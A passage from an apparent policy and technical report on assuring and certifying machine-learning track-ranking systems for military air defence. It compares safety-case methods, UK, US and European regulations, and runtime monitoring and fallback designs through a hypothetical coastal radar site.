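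Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the US Department of Defense, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, propose a broader method in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. It starts from the claim that a system operating within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The claim includes usefulness, so a ranking model that never flagged a civil aircraft but missed every drone would fail to meet it.

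The framework's process has three phases. Developers first prepare by defining claims and deciding how reviewers will judge them. They then establish assurance through repeated tests and improvements. Finally, they maintain it by monitoring the system and reassessing it at intervals and after major changes. The framework puts safety, computer security, legal and performance evidence into a single case because separate reviews can each miss a danger that involves more than one of these areas. For example, security testers might examine the coastal site's network while safety engineers examine its sensors, without either group considering an opponent who deceives the model with decoys.

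Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the test methods and acceptable levels of risk to others, so the coastal site would learn from their framework that it should set a success rate, but not whether to choose 95% or 99%. They present the framework as a way to field AI faster and more safely, but acknowledge that programmes need more detail to apply it.

Civil aviation researchers use an approach called overarching properties. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, apply it to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the report, but it isn't FAA policy. In this approach, developers argue that a product is safe by showing that it has three properties:

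- Intent: the developers' definition of what the product should do is correct and complete compared with what its users need.
- Correctness: the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

At the coastal site, the geese and the radar update are problems of correctness if the developers should have foreseen them. The decoys are a problem of intent, because even a model that ranks tracks exactly as required doesn't give the operator what the site needs.

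Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network, since engineers can't trace its individual parts to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead ask developers to identify how the component could fail, and to guard against each failure either in the component or further along the system. Their aircraft has three cameras, each with its own neural network to estimate the aircraft's position. If all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight computer must announce a failure.

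That rule works only if the three networks make different errors. If they shared the same training data, darkness might push all their errors in the same direction, and the computer would detect no disagreement. Simulator results in the report suggest that darkness is a weakness. A network trained only on mornings had an error score of 2.3 on other mornings and 103 at night. Training on all lighting conditions cut the night-time score to 15.7, still well above the same network's scores of 2.7 to 3.7 at other times.

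The design also has a filter that rejects inputs unlike the training data, in which case the network produces no output. Paul and colleagues list sensor updates and recalibration among the changes that could trigger it. At the coastal site, the radar update could cause such a filter to reject every track. An empty list is easier to notice than a wrong one, but it is no more help in finding the drone, so the site would again need its hand-written rule. The report leaves open how to define an unusual input when the data are complex, and how to estimate the probability that a network will fail.

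### Thales' work on naval cameras

The defence company Thales has begun to apply AMLAS to naval electro-optical sensors, which detect visible or infrared light. A Thales UK safety engineer outlined the work at UDT, a naval technology conference, in April 2026. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) proposes stricter assurance as a system gains autonomy and the human's role shifts from approving each action to only supervising. The design includes health monitoring and watchdogs (timers that react when software stops responding), and it can keep working after a fault.

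Murali uses two kinds of hazard analysis. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with malfunctions in this work. Analysts ask how an instruction or information could cause harm if it were missing, wrong or late. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which comes from the car industry, deals with equipment that works as designed in an environment that doesn't suit it. For example, a thermal camera with no fault may still detect very little through sea fog.

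A safety case for a ranking model must address both malfunctions and hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. A broken broadcast receiver at the coastal site is a malfunction. The October geese cause trouble even though every sensor reports them accurately and the software runs as written, so a hazard analysis that covered only faults would miss them. Under SOTIF, the developers would ask which weather, wildlife and traffic the model can't handle, and either exclude those conditions from its operational design domain or test the model in them.

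The published summary of the talk is evidence that a defence manufacturer considers AMLAS usable, but it gives no test results to show that the method made a naval system safer. Thales' *Trusted AI for the Integrated Force* (2026), a paper for UK defence planners, also calls for safety cases, red-team trials, checks for changes in the data, and control over system configurations. Thales sells military systems and would benefit if the government adopted its proposals. The paper's central point is still consistent with the failures at the coastal site, where most of the remedies lie outside the model.

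### When a tidy argument rests on weak evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that a well-formed argument can hide weak evidence. A safety case diagram links each claim to a document cited as evidence, and the diagram looks equally complete whether that document reports 299 varied flights or the same flight repeated 299 times. Developers also write the case to win approval, so they have a reason to look for favourable evidence. According to Hawley, the request to release Patriot's revised software after the Iraq war left out most of the human performance problems that testers had found.

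In the York stop-sign example, the images come from a different camera from the one on the car, and the developers accept them because the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. That may be reasonable, but it is a judgement, and a reader who saw only the completed box for "relevance" would not know it. The judgement matters, since Liu and colleagues' vehicle-recognition networks lost most of their accuracy in new surroundings even with the same sensor.

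Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the case should show its weaknesses. They suggest building a counter-case to try to prove the claim false. They also held two workshops where outside specialists looked for defeaters in their templates. Reviewers of the coastal case might ask whether the flights included rain, who identified the harmless tracks, and whether the drone's pilot always took the same route. The developers would have to answer these questions in the case or narrow the claim.

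They also propose stating how much confidence each claim deserves. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the test flights were representative and, if they were, 95% confident in the 99% success rate. If unrepresentative flights would provide no support for that rate, the assessor's overall confidence is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. Bloomfield and colleagues call such calculations a research topic and expect most assessors to use a qualitative judgement such as "adequate". The 90% is itself a judgement, and the calculation shows its effect on overall confidence but doesn't make it more accurate.

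Another safeguard is to make verification independent of development. AMLAS separates the two, and Paul and colleagues require separate data for each, so that developers can't fit the model to the test data. But separate teams can still miss the same problem. If both teams at the coastal site collected their data in summer, neither would find the problem with the geese.

These replies make weak evidence easier to find, but only if the reviewers have enough time, expertise and authority to reject the case. They also can't reveal a defeater nobody has thought of. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies, which should show whether teams can use it and whether it produces a clear safety case. To learn whether it also prevents accidents, researchers would need to compare systems in service, and few such systems exist.

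Approval by checklist, the usual alternative to a safety case, can also miss gaps in testing. An inspector can tick "tested in representative conditions" for a coastal site without asking which months the test flights covered. If the flights ran only from April to September, a safety case that lists those months as an assumption at least gives operators a reason to question the model's ranks in October.

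## What do military certification rules require?

Once developers have a safety case, somebody with authority must decide whether the system may enter service. Armed forces usually divide this into four decisions:

- Airworthiness approval: whether an aircraft and its equipment are safe to fly.
- System-safety acceptance: whether the project has found the hazards of the whole system and reduced them far enough.
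- Operational testing: whether ordinary crews can do their job with the system in realistic conditions.
- Legal weapons review: whether international law would forbid some or all uses of a new weapon.

National rules differ, but the requirements generally depend on where the ranking model is installed. The table compares the coastal site, a surveillance aircraft whose model ranks the objects its camera detects, and a warship whose model ranks tracks in the combat system.

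| Decision | Coastal site | Surveillance aircraft | Warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness approval | Not normally | The aircraft always, the model only if it can affect the flight | Not normally |
| System-safety acceptance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operational testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal weapons review | If the model helps to direct weapons | If the model helps to direct weapons | Yes, as part of the weapon system |

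Airworthiness rules protect people from failures of the aircraft that carries the equipment. They don't normally cover equipment on the ground that could lead a crew to shoot an aircraft down. An aviation authority therefore wouldn't normally examine a model at a coastal site that could mark an airliner as hostile, even though it examines the airliner's flight software.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to conduct a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers ask, among other things, whether a force could direct the weapon at military targets and not at civilians. They rely on engineers for the error rates, so a gap in the test data can leave a gap in the legal opinion.

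### The UK's directive on military AI

The UK's main policy is JSP 936, a joint service publication. Its first part is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The policy applies to AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need. Its examples include object recognition for ISR, learned command-and-control software and decision-support tools, so it covers the coastal site, the aircraft and the warship. It might also cover hand-written threat rules, because the ministry counts expert systems and fuzzy logic as AI.

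Requirements marked "must" are compulsory, and those marked "should" are recommended practice. A project that can't comply may adapt the requirements if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The ministry calls the policy an "ideal end state" in many respects, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry committed to reviewing the policy at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

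Projects with greater ethical risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm once safeguards are in place, need more senior approval. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. A defence-wide committee considers major risks. Severe or critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention, so connecting the coastal model to weapons could move the decision to a higher level even if the software stayed the same.

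JSP 936 requires teams to define the operating conditions, test the model across them and at their edges, and show that it behaves safely outside them. In service, teams must monitor whether the surroundings still match those conditions. JSP 936 doesn't mention clutter or seasons, so how much this helps in October depends on how the coastal site's developers defined the conditions. A limit of "up to 60 tracks" would cover a day with 30 geese among 60 tracks, and the monitoring would raise no alarm. If the definition also allowed no more than five birds, the site would leave its approved conditions when the migration started. The ministry also requires teams to state the distributions of the training and test data, which would reveal how few geese the data included.

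Several requirements cover changes to sensors. Teams that tested the model on one system must analyse how the operational system differs, including its inputs. After "substantive modifications" to the system that hosts the AI, they must show that performance is still satisfactory. The ministry gives new processors and operating systems as non-exhaustive examples. Doubling the radar's scan interval from four seconds to eight should count as one, because it makes the model miss its 30-second limit. But a crew that set the radar's north reference one degree wrong would not think it had modified anything, so only monitoring could catch that error. The ministry recommends, but does not require, collecting training data from sensors with the same characteristics as those in service.

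The provisions on adversaries are firmer. The security analysis must cover misleading inputs and poisoned training data, and assurance must cover foreseeable departures from the approved conditions, including those an opponent causes. Teams also have to consider whether the system should stop when it fails ("fail safe") or keep working in a reduced form ("fail operational"). Stopping suits a machine that is harmless when switched off, but the coastal site would need its hand-written rule as a fallback.

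When developers update a model, they must test both its new and old behaviour. The ministry names the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one ability while learning another. For example, a model retrained on data about geese in autumn might get worse at finding drones in summer.

The ministry asks for a level of confidence that matches how much users rely on the system, and tells teams not to adopt AI where the uncertainty is too great. It sets no success rates, sample sizes or monitoring intervals. For AI that replaces existing software or a human decision, it suggests that performance "globally at least equivalent" to the old approach may be an appropriate target.

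A model could meet that target despite a seasonal weakness. Suppose the coastal site's hand-written rule lists 97% of approaching drones in time in every month, while the learned model lists 99% in ten months of the year but only 90% in October and November. If the same number of drones approach each month, the model averages 97.5% and passes. But in those two months it misses 10% of drones, compared with 3% for the old rule, and an opponent who discovered this would have a good reason to attack then.

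### How the policy reaches developers and suppliers

The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published an AI Practitioner's Handbook to help developers follow JSP 936. Whittaker describes its templates in *AI and Defence*. A model card records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and a system card records the risks and surroundings of the system that uses it. At the coastal site, developers could record in the model card that the test flights took place between April and September, and in the system card that the radar scanned every four seconds. Someone planning the radar change could then check both cards. The handbook treats assurance as a repeating cycle. Its section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

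Suppliers have to do much of this work, and contracts determine what they must hand over. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the UK has no separate route for buying software or AI and has not yet turned JSP 936's monitoring duty into concrete contract arrangements. JSP 936 recommends considering access to data and algorithms, as well as to the finished model, when drawing up contracts. If the coastal site's contract gave the force only the model, the force could discover the problem with the geese but would have to pay the supplier, on the supplier's terms, to retrain the model.

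### Why the software standards don't fit easily

JSP 936 refers safety-related projects to two older Ministry of Defence standards. Defence Standard 00-056 (often written 00-56), *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), covers the safety of the whole system. Defence Standard 00-055 (often written 00-55), *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), covers the system's software and programmable hardware. According to JSP 936, 00-055 applies to machine learning but to no other kind of AI.

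Conventional software assurance traces each requirement down to the code. For example, a requirement to rank tracks by how soon they will reach the site is refined into a requirement to divide distance by closing speed, which is then traced to the line of code that does the division. An inspector can follow the trace in either direction to find requirements that were not implemented or code that no requirement explains.

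With a trained model, developers usually can't trace a requirement through to the detailed design. The developers of the coastal model can write "list an approaching drone within 30 seconds", but they can't point to the weights that implement it. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges this and instead requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together achieve what the original requirement intended. The data then serve as part of the detailed design, so leaving out October's data is comparable to leaving a step out of a conventional specification.

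Sites with missiles have additional software that needs approval. *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice from the UK's Defence Safety Authority, builds on Defence Standard 00-055 for ordnance, munitions and explosives. It covers how much safety evidence the parties should agree on and provides for independent technical evaluation.

### The Military Aviation Authority's notices

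The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates military flying, advised developers in February 2024 that its existing principles would apply until suitable AI standards existed. The MAA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) also promised aviation standards for AI "in due course".

On 10 October 2025 the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) replaced that notice with a longer one, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which again relies on existing principles but no longer promises separate standards. The new notice is only guidance. It is listed on the MAA's page *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), last updated in August 2026, which states that notices "do not constitute Regulatory requirements". In its plans for 2026/27, the MAA (2026) expects its further work on AI and autonomy to produce advice, not specific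 regulation.

In 2025 the scope widened from safety-critical systems with a "direct influence" on an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features, as in the earlier notice, to safety-related systems with "an influence" on them. A surveillance aircraft's ranking model that only sorts pictures for an analyst is probably still outside the scope. If the autopilot flies towards whichever object the model ranks first, the model is within it, because it influences the flight path.

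For a certified aircraft, the developer should propose a way of assuring the AI and get the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) to agree to it, using a document called a military certification review item. The MAA recommends that early projects train a model on large, high-quality data sets and then leave it fixed while it is in use. It also recommends conventional software monitors to limit what the system can do. It says systems that adjust themselves in service would bring "significant certification challenges". The methods it suggests considering include AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems).

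Smaller drones may not need a certificate. For those that don't, the MAA sets the level of scrutiny largely by the risk to people involved in the operation and to the public. A light surveillance drone that could hardly hurt anyone in a crash might therefore get little scrutiny, even though a wrong label from its camera could mislead a crew armed with missiles.

The MAA's guidance would apply to the coastal site if its software were part of military air traffic equipment. The developers would then raise a similar review item for new AI and for modifications that add AI to equipment already in service.

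The notice contains nothing specific about clutter, seasons or enemy tactics. The MAA has a separate air traffic regulation, "Clutter on Situational Displays", which it plans to review in 2026/27. Air traffic controllers and air defence operators look at similar radar pictures, so this regulation could be a useful starting point for an air defence rule.

### US system safety and the autonomous-weapons directive

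The US military's standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882. Under this standard, project teams rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, reduce the risk, and ask an official of suitable rank to accept the remaining risk. The standard can apply to a ground site, an aircraft sensor or a ship's combat system.

Directive 3000.09 is narrower, covering autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The coastal model doesn't meet this definition if an operator selects every target, but it may still fall under the directive, which also covers semi-autonomous weapons. In these, software may find, track and prioritise targets while a human selects which ones to engage.

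A ranking aid that isn't part of a weapon system, such as a model that orders pictures for an intelligence analyst, falls outside these rules. The warship's model would normally fall under them. It is part of a semi-autonomous weapon if the crew selects the targets, and part of an autonomous one if the ship fires at the top-ranked track without waiting for the crew. Changing the firing mode can therefore change which rules apply, even if the ranking model stays the same.

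*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) examined the edition of the directive in force at the time. In cases of "urgent military operational need", senior officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the testing requirements, but not the legal review. The directive didn't define this term, which left room for broad interpretation. The paper concludes that the legal review was in effect the only binding check at the design stage. A waiver would be most likely at the start of a war, when the enemy's equipment and the traffic around a site may change fastest.

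The Defense Department reissued the directive in 2023, so the account of waivers describes the earlier rules. The department also has a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues is a non-binding proposal.

### Learning assurance in European civil aviation

National airworthiness authorities regulate military aircraft in Europe, because the law governing the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) excludes them. The European Defence Agency publishes common criteria that map civil and military standards to each other, and each country uses these criteria to write its own requirements. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would not apply to the coastal site's ranking model, but it could apply if the manufacturer sold a version to a civil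 airport.

Military authorities often adapt civil standards, however, so they may still draw on the civil work on AI. The main idea in that work is the W-shaped process, described in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, 2025), a conference paper from Airbus Defence and Space. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests, and the W joins two of these Vs.

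In the first V, developers write the requirements for the machine-learning component, define its operating conditions, collect data, then train and test the model. In the second, they turn the trained model into software and hardware for the aircraft and test it again. For the coastal site, the first round of tests would show whether the model lists drones in time, and the second whether it still does so on the site's own computer. The second round can catch errors, such as rounding errors, that appear only on the computer where the model will be used.

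EASA issued the second edition of its guidance in 2024. It covers AI that assists humans and AI that collaborates with them. EASA also began a rulemaking task to turn the guidance into general requirements and then adapt them for particular parts of aviation. In 2025 it planned to start with technical specifications instead of binding law.

Two committees, EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe and G-34 of the US-based standards body SAE, are jointly writing the detailed industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. They published a statement of concerns in 2021 and had reached a seventh draft of the standard in 2024. The MAA still described it as under development in October 2025. The first edition is to cover supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, so it won't cover models that learn in use, such as a coastal model that updates itself from each day's tracks. This doesn't exclude a model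 that developers retrain every winter and approve again.

### What Airbus found in two military examples

The Airbus researchers applied the first half of the W to two hypothetical systems. The first finds a receiving aircraft in camera images from a tanker during aerial refuelling. The second, which is closer to track ranking, is an ISR drone that uses an infrared camera and a neural network to find vehicles, military sites and weapons for a human operator.

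de Cacqueray and colleagues found that the process could be applied to both. For the ISR drone, they wrote requirements to work in all four seasons, by day and night, and in five kinds of terrain, and to withstand decoys. They then turned these into requirements for the data. For example, 10% of the images in the main training and test sets must contain decoys, and 40% in the set that tests robustness.

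The example also shows how a condition can be lost between the system requirements and the data requirements. The system requirements include all four seasons, but the listed data requirements divide the images only by time of day and by setting (snow, forest, sea, mountains and urban areas). They don't require any images of autumn, or of desert, which was one of the original five terrains. The researchers present these lists as illustrations, so a real project might have filled the gaps. But a reviewer who checked the data only against the listed data requirements would have passed a set that had no images of autumn or desert.

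A second problem is the safety rating. Civil aviation engineers give each function a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The refuelling detector got level D because its failures could have minor effects. The ISR detector got level E on the grounds that it informs a human who makes the decision. Level E is reasonable for the risk of the drone crashing, but it leaves out the people whom a force might attack after the detector labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher. The Airbus team recommends following the learning-assurance process anyway, for the sake of the mission, but at level E this is largely voluntary.

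The researchers identify three difficulties that civil aviation rarely has to the same degree:

- Secrecy: a customer may not tell the manufacturer everything about the mission or share real recordings, so the operating conditions and test data may be incomplete.
- Adversaries: an enemy can use decoys or infrared jammers to create conditions that the developers didn't define.
- Pace: the model may need updates more often than the civil process expects, with a new approval each time.

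The paper suggests involving the customer in training, generating synthetic images, testing with deceptive examples and adapting the draft standard to allow faster updates. Synthetic images can fill gaps, such as a missing season, but only if the manufacturer knows the gap exists. The cases are invented and the paper reports no trained model or test results, so it offers evidence of how well the process fits military work but not of whether the process makes systems safer. It also leaves out human factors and information security, which matter a great deal when an operator is using a list that an enemy is trying to manipulate.

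### Adapting old rules or writing new ones

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) argues for adapting existing rules mainly because an AI system, like any other, needs enough evidence of the right kind. As the MAA points out, conventional complex software cannot be tested under every foreseeable condition either, and regulators have learned to approve it. Existing rules already give people the power to refuse approval, and separate AI rules could divide responsibility for a single ship or air-defence site. New rules also take a long time to write. ED-324/ARP6983, for example, was still unfinished four years after the committees set out their concerns.

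The *White paper* (2026), a study of how civilian research could transfer to defence, argues that new rules are needed because existing certification assumes deterministic software. It adds that adversaries and unfamiliar conditions can undermine a safety argument that relies on testing alone. A trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same output for the same input, so determinism is not quite the right distinction, but nobody can work out from the network's design what it will do with a new input. The broken trace in JSP 936 is a more exact description of this problem, which affects a fixed ranking model as much as one that keeps learning.

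*Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) found that military efforts lagged behind civil ones and proposed a NATO standard. A shared standard would help when allies exchange tracks, because a British operator could then interpret a French frigate's score the same way its crew does. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the UK published JSP 936.

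The evidence favours keeping the existing authorities and adding specific military requirements. JSP 936 already contains a general duty that could catch the problems caused by the October geese, the slower radar and the decoys, but it lacks the detail to stop a hurried project from defining its conditions too loosely. A short supplement could require developers to list the seasons and sensor settings they tested, say which changes trigger new tests, and include harm to people outside the platform in the safety rating, which would move Airbus's ISR detector out of level E. It wouldn't solve the problem of pace, because each extra requirement adds work to every update.

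### What each regime provides for

In the table below, "silent" means the text has no specific provision on the subject, though a general duty may still apply. "Not examined" means the comparison doesn't cover the text's provisions on the subject, though there may well be some.

| Regime | Clutter and season | Sensor changes | Adversary adaptation | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: JSP 936 (2024) | Silent, but teams must define, test and monitor operating conditions | Teams must analyse differences in inputs and show performance after "substantive" modifications | Teams must analyse misleading inputs and poisoned data, and assure behaviour under foreseeable enemy action | Teams must test old and new behaviour |
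| UK: Defence Standards 00-055 (2021) and 00-056 (2023) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| UK: MAA notice on AI (2025), guidance only | Silent, but advises a defined set of operating conditions | Silent on aircraft sensors; asks for a review item when a modification brings AI into air traffic equipment | Silent | Advises fixed models and warns about those that adapt in use |
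| US: MIL-STD-882, Directive 3000.09 and the AI testing manual | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Europe: EASA guidance and draft ED-324/ARP6983, civil only | Developers define operating conditions in detail; specific provisions not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Draft standard does not cover learning in use |
| EU AI Act | Excludes purely military systems | Excludes purely military systems | Excludes purely military systems | Excludes purely military systems |

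## How does an approval stay valid after the system enters service?

An approval is based on evidence about particular sensors, traffic and opponents, and any of these can change once the ranking model is in use. The force therefore needs runtime monitors, which run alongside the model and warn when it or its inputs leave the conditions the evidence covers. It also needs another way to rank tracks while the model's reliability is in doubt, and a procedure for approving a retrained model.

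### Three kinds of runtime monitor

The simplest monitor compares the state of the site with the conditions declared in the safety case. At the coastal site, it could warn when the radar follows more than 60 tracks, when scans are not four seconds apart, or when the broadcast receiver fails. Such checks are easy to run and explain, but they cover only declared conditions that the equipment reports correctly. They would not detect that a radar's north reference was one degree out. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) add in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that a complete list of conditions is hard to write for software that must recognise objects in the outside world.

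Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input lies from the training data. It can flag a drone that flies faster than any in the training data, even if nobody thought to declare a speed limit. The learned clutter models described earlier apply the same idea to raw echoes. Such a monitor misses an adversary whose behaviour resembles the training data. If a drone flies like a light aircraft, its track resembles the light-aircraft tracks used in training, so the model ranks it low and the monitor does not flag it. Fenn and colleagues also point out that many of these monitors are themselves machine-learning models, so they need their own safety evidence.

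A monitor that examines tracks one at a time can also miss crowding. Each of the 30 geese in October may look like a goose from the training data, and only their number is new. The site would need a second check that examines the whole radar picture.

The third kind of monitor checks outcomes by comparing the ranks with what the objects turned out to be. It measures what the force cares about, but the true answers often arrive late or never. If the operator never looks at a drone ranked eleventh, for example, no record shows that the model ranked it wrongly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that engineers therefore watch for changes in the inputs and predictions instead. These changes are ambiguous. If the share of tracks scoring above 0.7 rises from 2% to 5%, the cause could be geese, a faulty receiver or a real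 attack.

The site can produce some true answers by flying its own test drone. Suppose it flies the drone once a day, and the model's success rate has fallen from 99% to 90%. The site would need 29 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one late listing. A model still at 99% would have a 25% chance of at least one late listing in 29 flights, so a single failure would not be enough to show that the success rate had fallen.

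### Forty-three alerts an hour

A system that scores 60 tracks every five seconds produces 43,200 scores an hour. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the operator gets about 43 false alerts an hour, or one every 83 seconds. If the camera takes 15 seconds to check each alert, the false ones take up 18% of its time. If conditions at the site move outside those tested once a day, there are more than 1,000 false alerts for each true one, and the operator will probably learn to ignore them all.

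Reducing false alerts to one per eight-hour watch would require a rate of about one in 346,000 scores. By the rule of three, developers would need more than a million independent scores without a false alert to support that rate. The site produces that many scores in a day, but successive scores of the same gull are far from independent.

That dependence also makes it possible to reduce the number of alerts. If a gull looks odd for a minute, it triggers twelve alerts, so grouping alerts by track would cut 43 an hour to about four. Waiting for three flags in a row would remove brief glitches, but it would delay a real warning by ten seconds and would still let through the gull that looks odd for a minute.

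The site could also keep most flags off the operator's display and count them instead. If flags were independent, the hourly total would usually stay within about 13 of the average of 43, so a total of 90 would be a clear sign that something had changed. A supervisor could act on such a rise in October, when the geese arrive. A single unfamiliar drone would barely change the count, so very unusual tracks near the site would still need their own alert.

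### A tracker that notices a change in clutter

Tracking programs rely on assumptions about clutter, measurement errors and how often the sensor detects an object. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that tests these assumptions separately. Its clutter check compares the number of false detections in each scan with the tracker's clutter assumption. If the assumed average is four, about 24% of scans should have two or fewer false detections. If the true average falls to two, that share rises to 68%. The monitor gives a difference more weight as evidence accumulates, so one scan with few false detections does not cause an alarm.

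The researchers simulated three sensors following one object and disturbed one of the sensors in three ways. They made its position errors four times as large for 100 time steps, halved its clutter for 50, and later cut its detection probability from 90% to 60% for another 50. They averaged the results over 200 runs.

After the clutter halved, the clutter score quickly crossed its alarm threshold. The standard consistency test, which compares each detection with its predicted position, missed the change. It detected the larger position errors faster than the new monitor did, but it also raised an alarm for a sensor that was working normally, which the new monitor did not.

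At the coastal site, a drop in clutter could mean that the radar had lost sensitivity and was detecting fewer drones. The experiment did not include a rise in clutter, which is the more common danger there. Griebel and colleagues expect a rise to be easier to detect because it makes the tracker follow false detections. Their clutter check ignores where the false detections occur, so it would miss clutter that moved from open water to the approach route without changing in total. Because the published curves are averages of 200 runs, they don't show how often a single site would get a false alarm.

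### Unknown vehicles in radar images

In ISR, the monitor may have to detect objects of types the model was not trained on. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, tested a method for this on synthetic-aperture radar images, which a radar builds up from echoes collected as it moves. They trained a network on five of ten types of military vehicle, then tested it on 3,502 images of all ten. Their method compares the network's internal description of a new image with its descriptions of training images. They fed the differences into several existing detectors, including OpenMax.

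Lee and Kim measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen unknown vehicle gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing gives 0.5. With a quarter of the training images, the modified OpenMax scored 0.83 and the original 0.74. When they swapped the known and unknown types, the modified version's score fell to 0.65 and the original's to 0.62. The modified version then flagged 54% of unknown vehicles, down from 83%.

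Both tests used the same vehicles and method, so a developer who had run only the first would have been badly misled. A force can't choose which unknown vehicles it will meet, so it can't state one detection rate for all of them. The score also fell with less training data. With the original division of types, it was 0.91 when Lee and Kim used all the training images and 0.59 when they used only 5%.

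The modified version also wrongly flagged 28% of the known vehicles in the first test. At the coastal site's scoring rate, that would mean about 12,000 false alerts an hour. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more unknown vehicles. The experiment used one collection of ground-vehicle images, so its percentages do not apply to aircraft tracks.

### A model that retrains itself

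*An Adaptive Real-Time Threat Severity Assessment System Using Machine Learning* (Nagamothu, Mahadev and Sai, 2026), a preprint without peer review, describes a system that monitors for drift and retrains itself. A neural network rates each object's threat as low, medium, high or critical. When the network's average confidence over the last 50 objects falls below a threshold, the system retrains the network on a sample of recent data.

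The researchers generated 100,000 artificial trajectories, on which the network was 96.4% accurate. When they made every object in the test 40% faster, the accuracy of a simpler model that did not retrain fell to 72.1%, while the adaptive system recovered to 91.2% within 200 observations. After a change in radar reflections, the figures were 68.3% and 89.7%.

This comparison does not show how much the drift monitor contributed, because the two systems also used different kinds of model. The paper also gives two accuracies for the simpler model under normal conditions, 96.4% and 92.1%. The correct labels for all the trajectories came from a fixed rule based on range, speed and payload. At the coastal site, 200 scores take about 17 seconds. In service, nobody would have correct labels for 200 new objects that soon, and a person would have no time to test the retrained model. The design also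 has no approval step.

Monitoring average confidence also misses some errors. If the network classifies a disguised drone as a light aircraft with high confidence, the average stays high and the monitor raises no alert.

A more basic fault in the published score, S = 0.7P + 0.3g, is that it rises with the network's confidence in its predicted level, even when that level is "low". P is that confidence, and g rises as the object gets closer. A distant gull that the network rates "low" with 98% confidence scores at least 0.69, which falls in the "high" band. A distant drone that it rates "critical" with 50% confidence scores about 0.35, which is "medium". A safety reviewer could find this fault by working through two tracks by hand, but not from the headline accuracy.

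Nagamothu and colleagues include a rule-based fallback, but the system uses it only when the machine-learning software is unavailable. The fallback would not take over from a model that was running normally but ranking tracks badly.

### What takes over when the model is in doubt

Fenn and colleagues, who work at BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center, examine how aircraft designers surround complex software with simpler checks. Four of their designs could apply to the coastal site:

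| Design | Response to a doubtful model | Difficulty at the coastal site |
|---|---|---|
| Active monitor | A monitor blocks the ranks or marks them invalid | The operator loses the list |
| Backup | The model detects its own failure and a hand-written rule takes over | The model can rank a drone eleventh without registering any fault |
| Combined | A separate monitor switches to the hand-written rule | The monitor has to recognise a bad ranking |
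| Runtime assurance | Trusted monitors check inputs and outputs, then switch to one or more alternatives | Choosing between alternatives can become as complex as the ranking itself |

In conventional aircraft software, runtime assurance lets designers build the monitor and backup to level A and the complex function only to level C. Fenn and colleagues consider the evidence for this approach in aviation compelling. But the monitor must detect every kind of failure under all operating conditions, and they doubt that this is feasible for machine learning. It is harder still for a ranking model, because a monitor can check whether an aircraft is too close to the ground but has no similar limit for separating good ranks from bad ones.

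The monitor needs reliable inputs. If it reads tracks processed by the model's software, an error in that software can cause errors in both the model and the monitor. One alternative is a separate sensor for conditions known to cause trouble, such as a wind gauge to warn of rough seas. Critics object that a monitor's sensors will usually be worse than the main system's.

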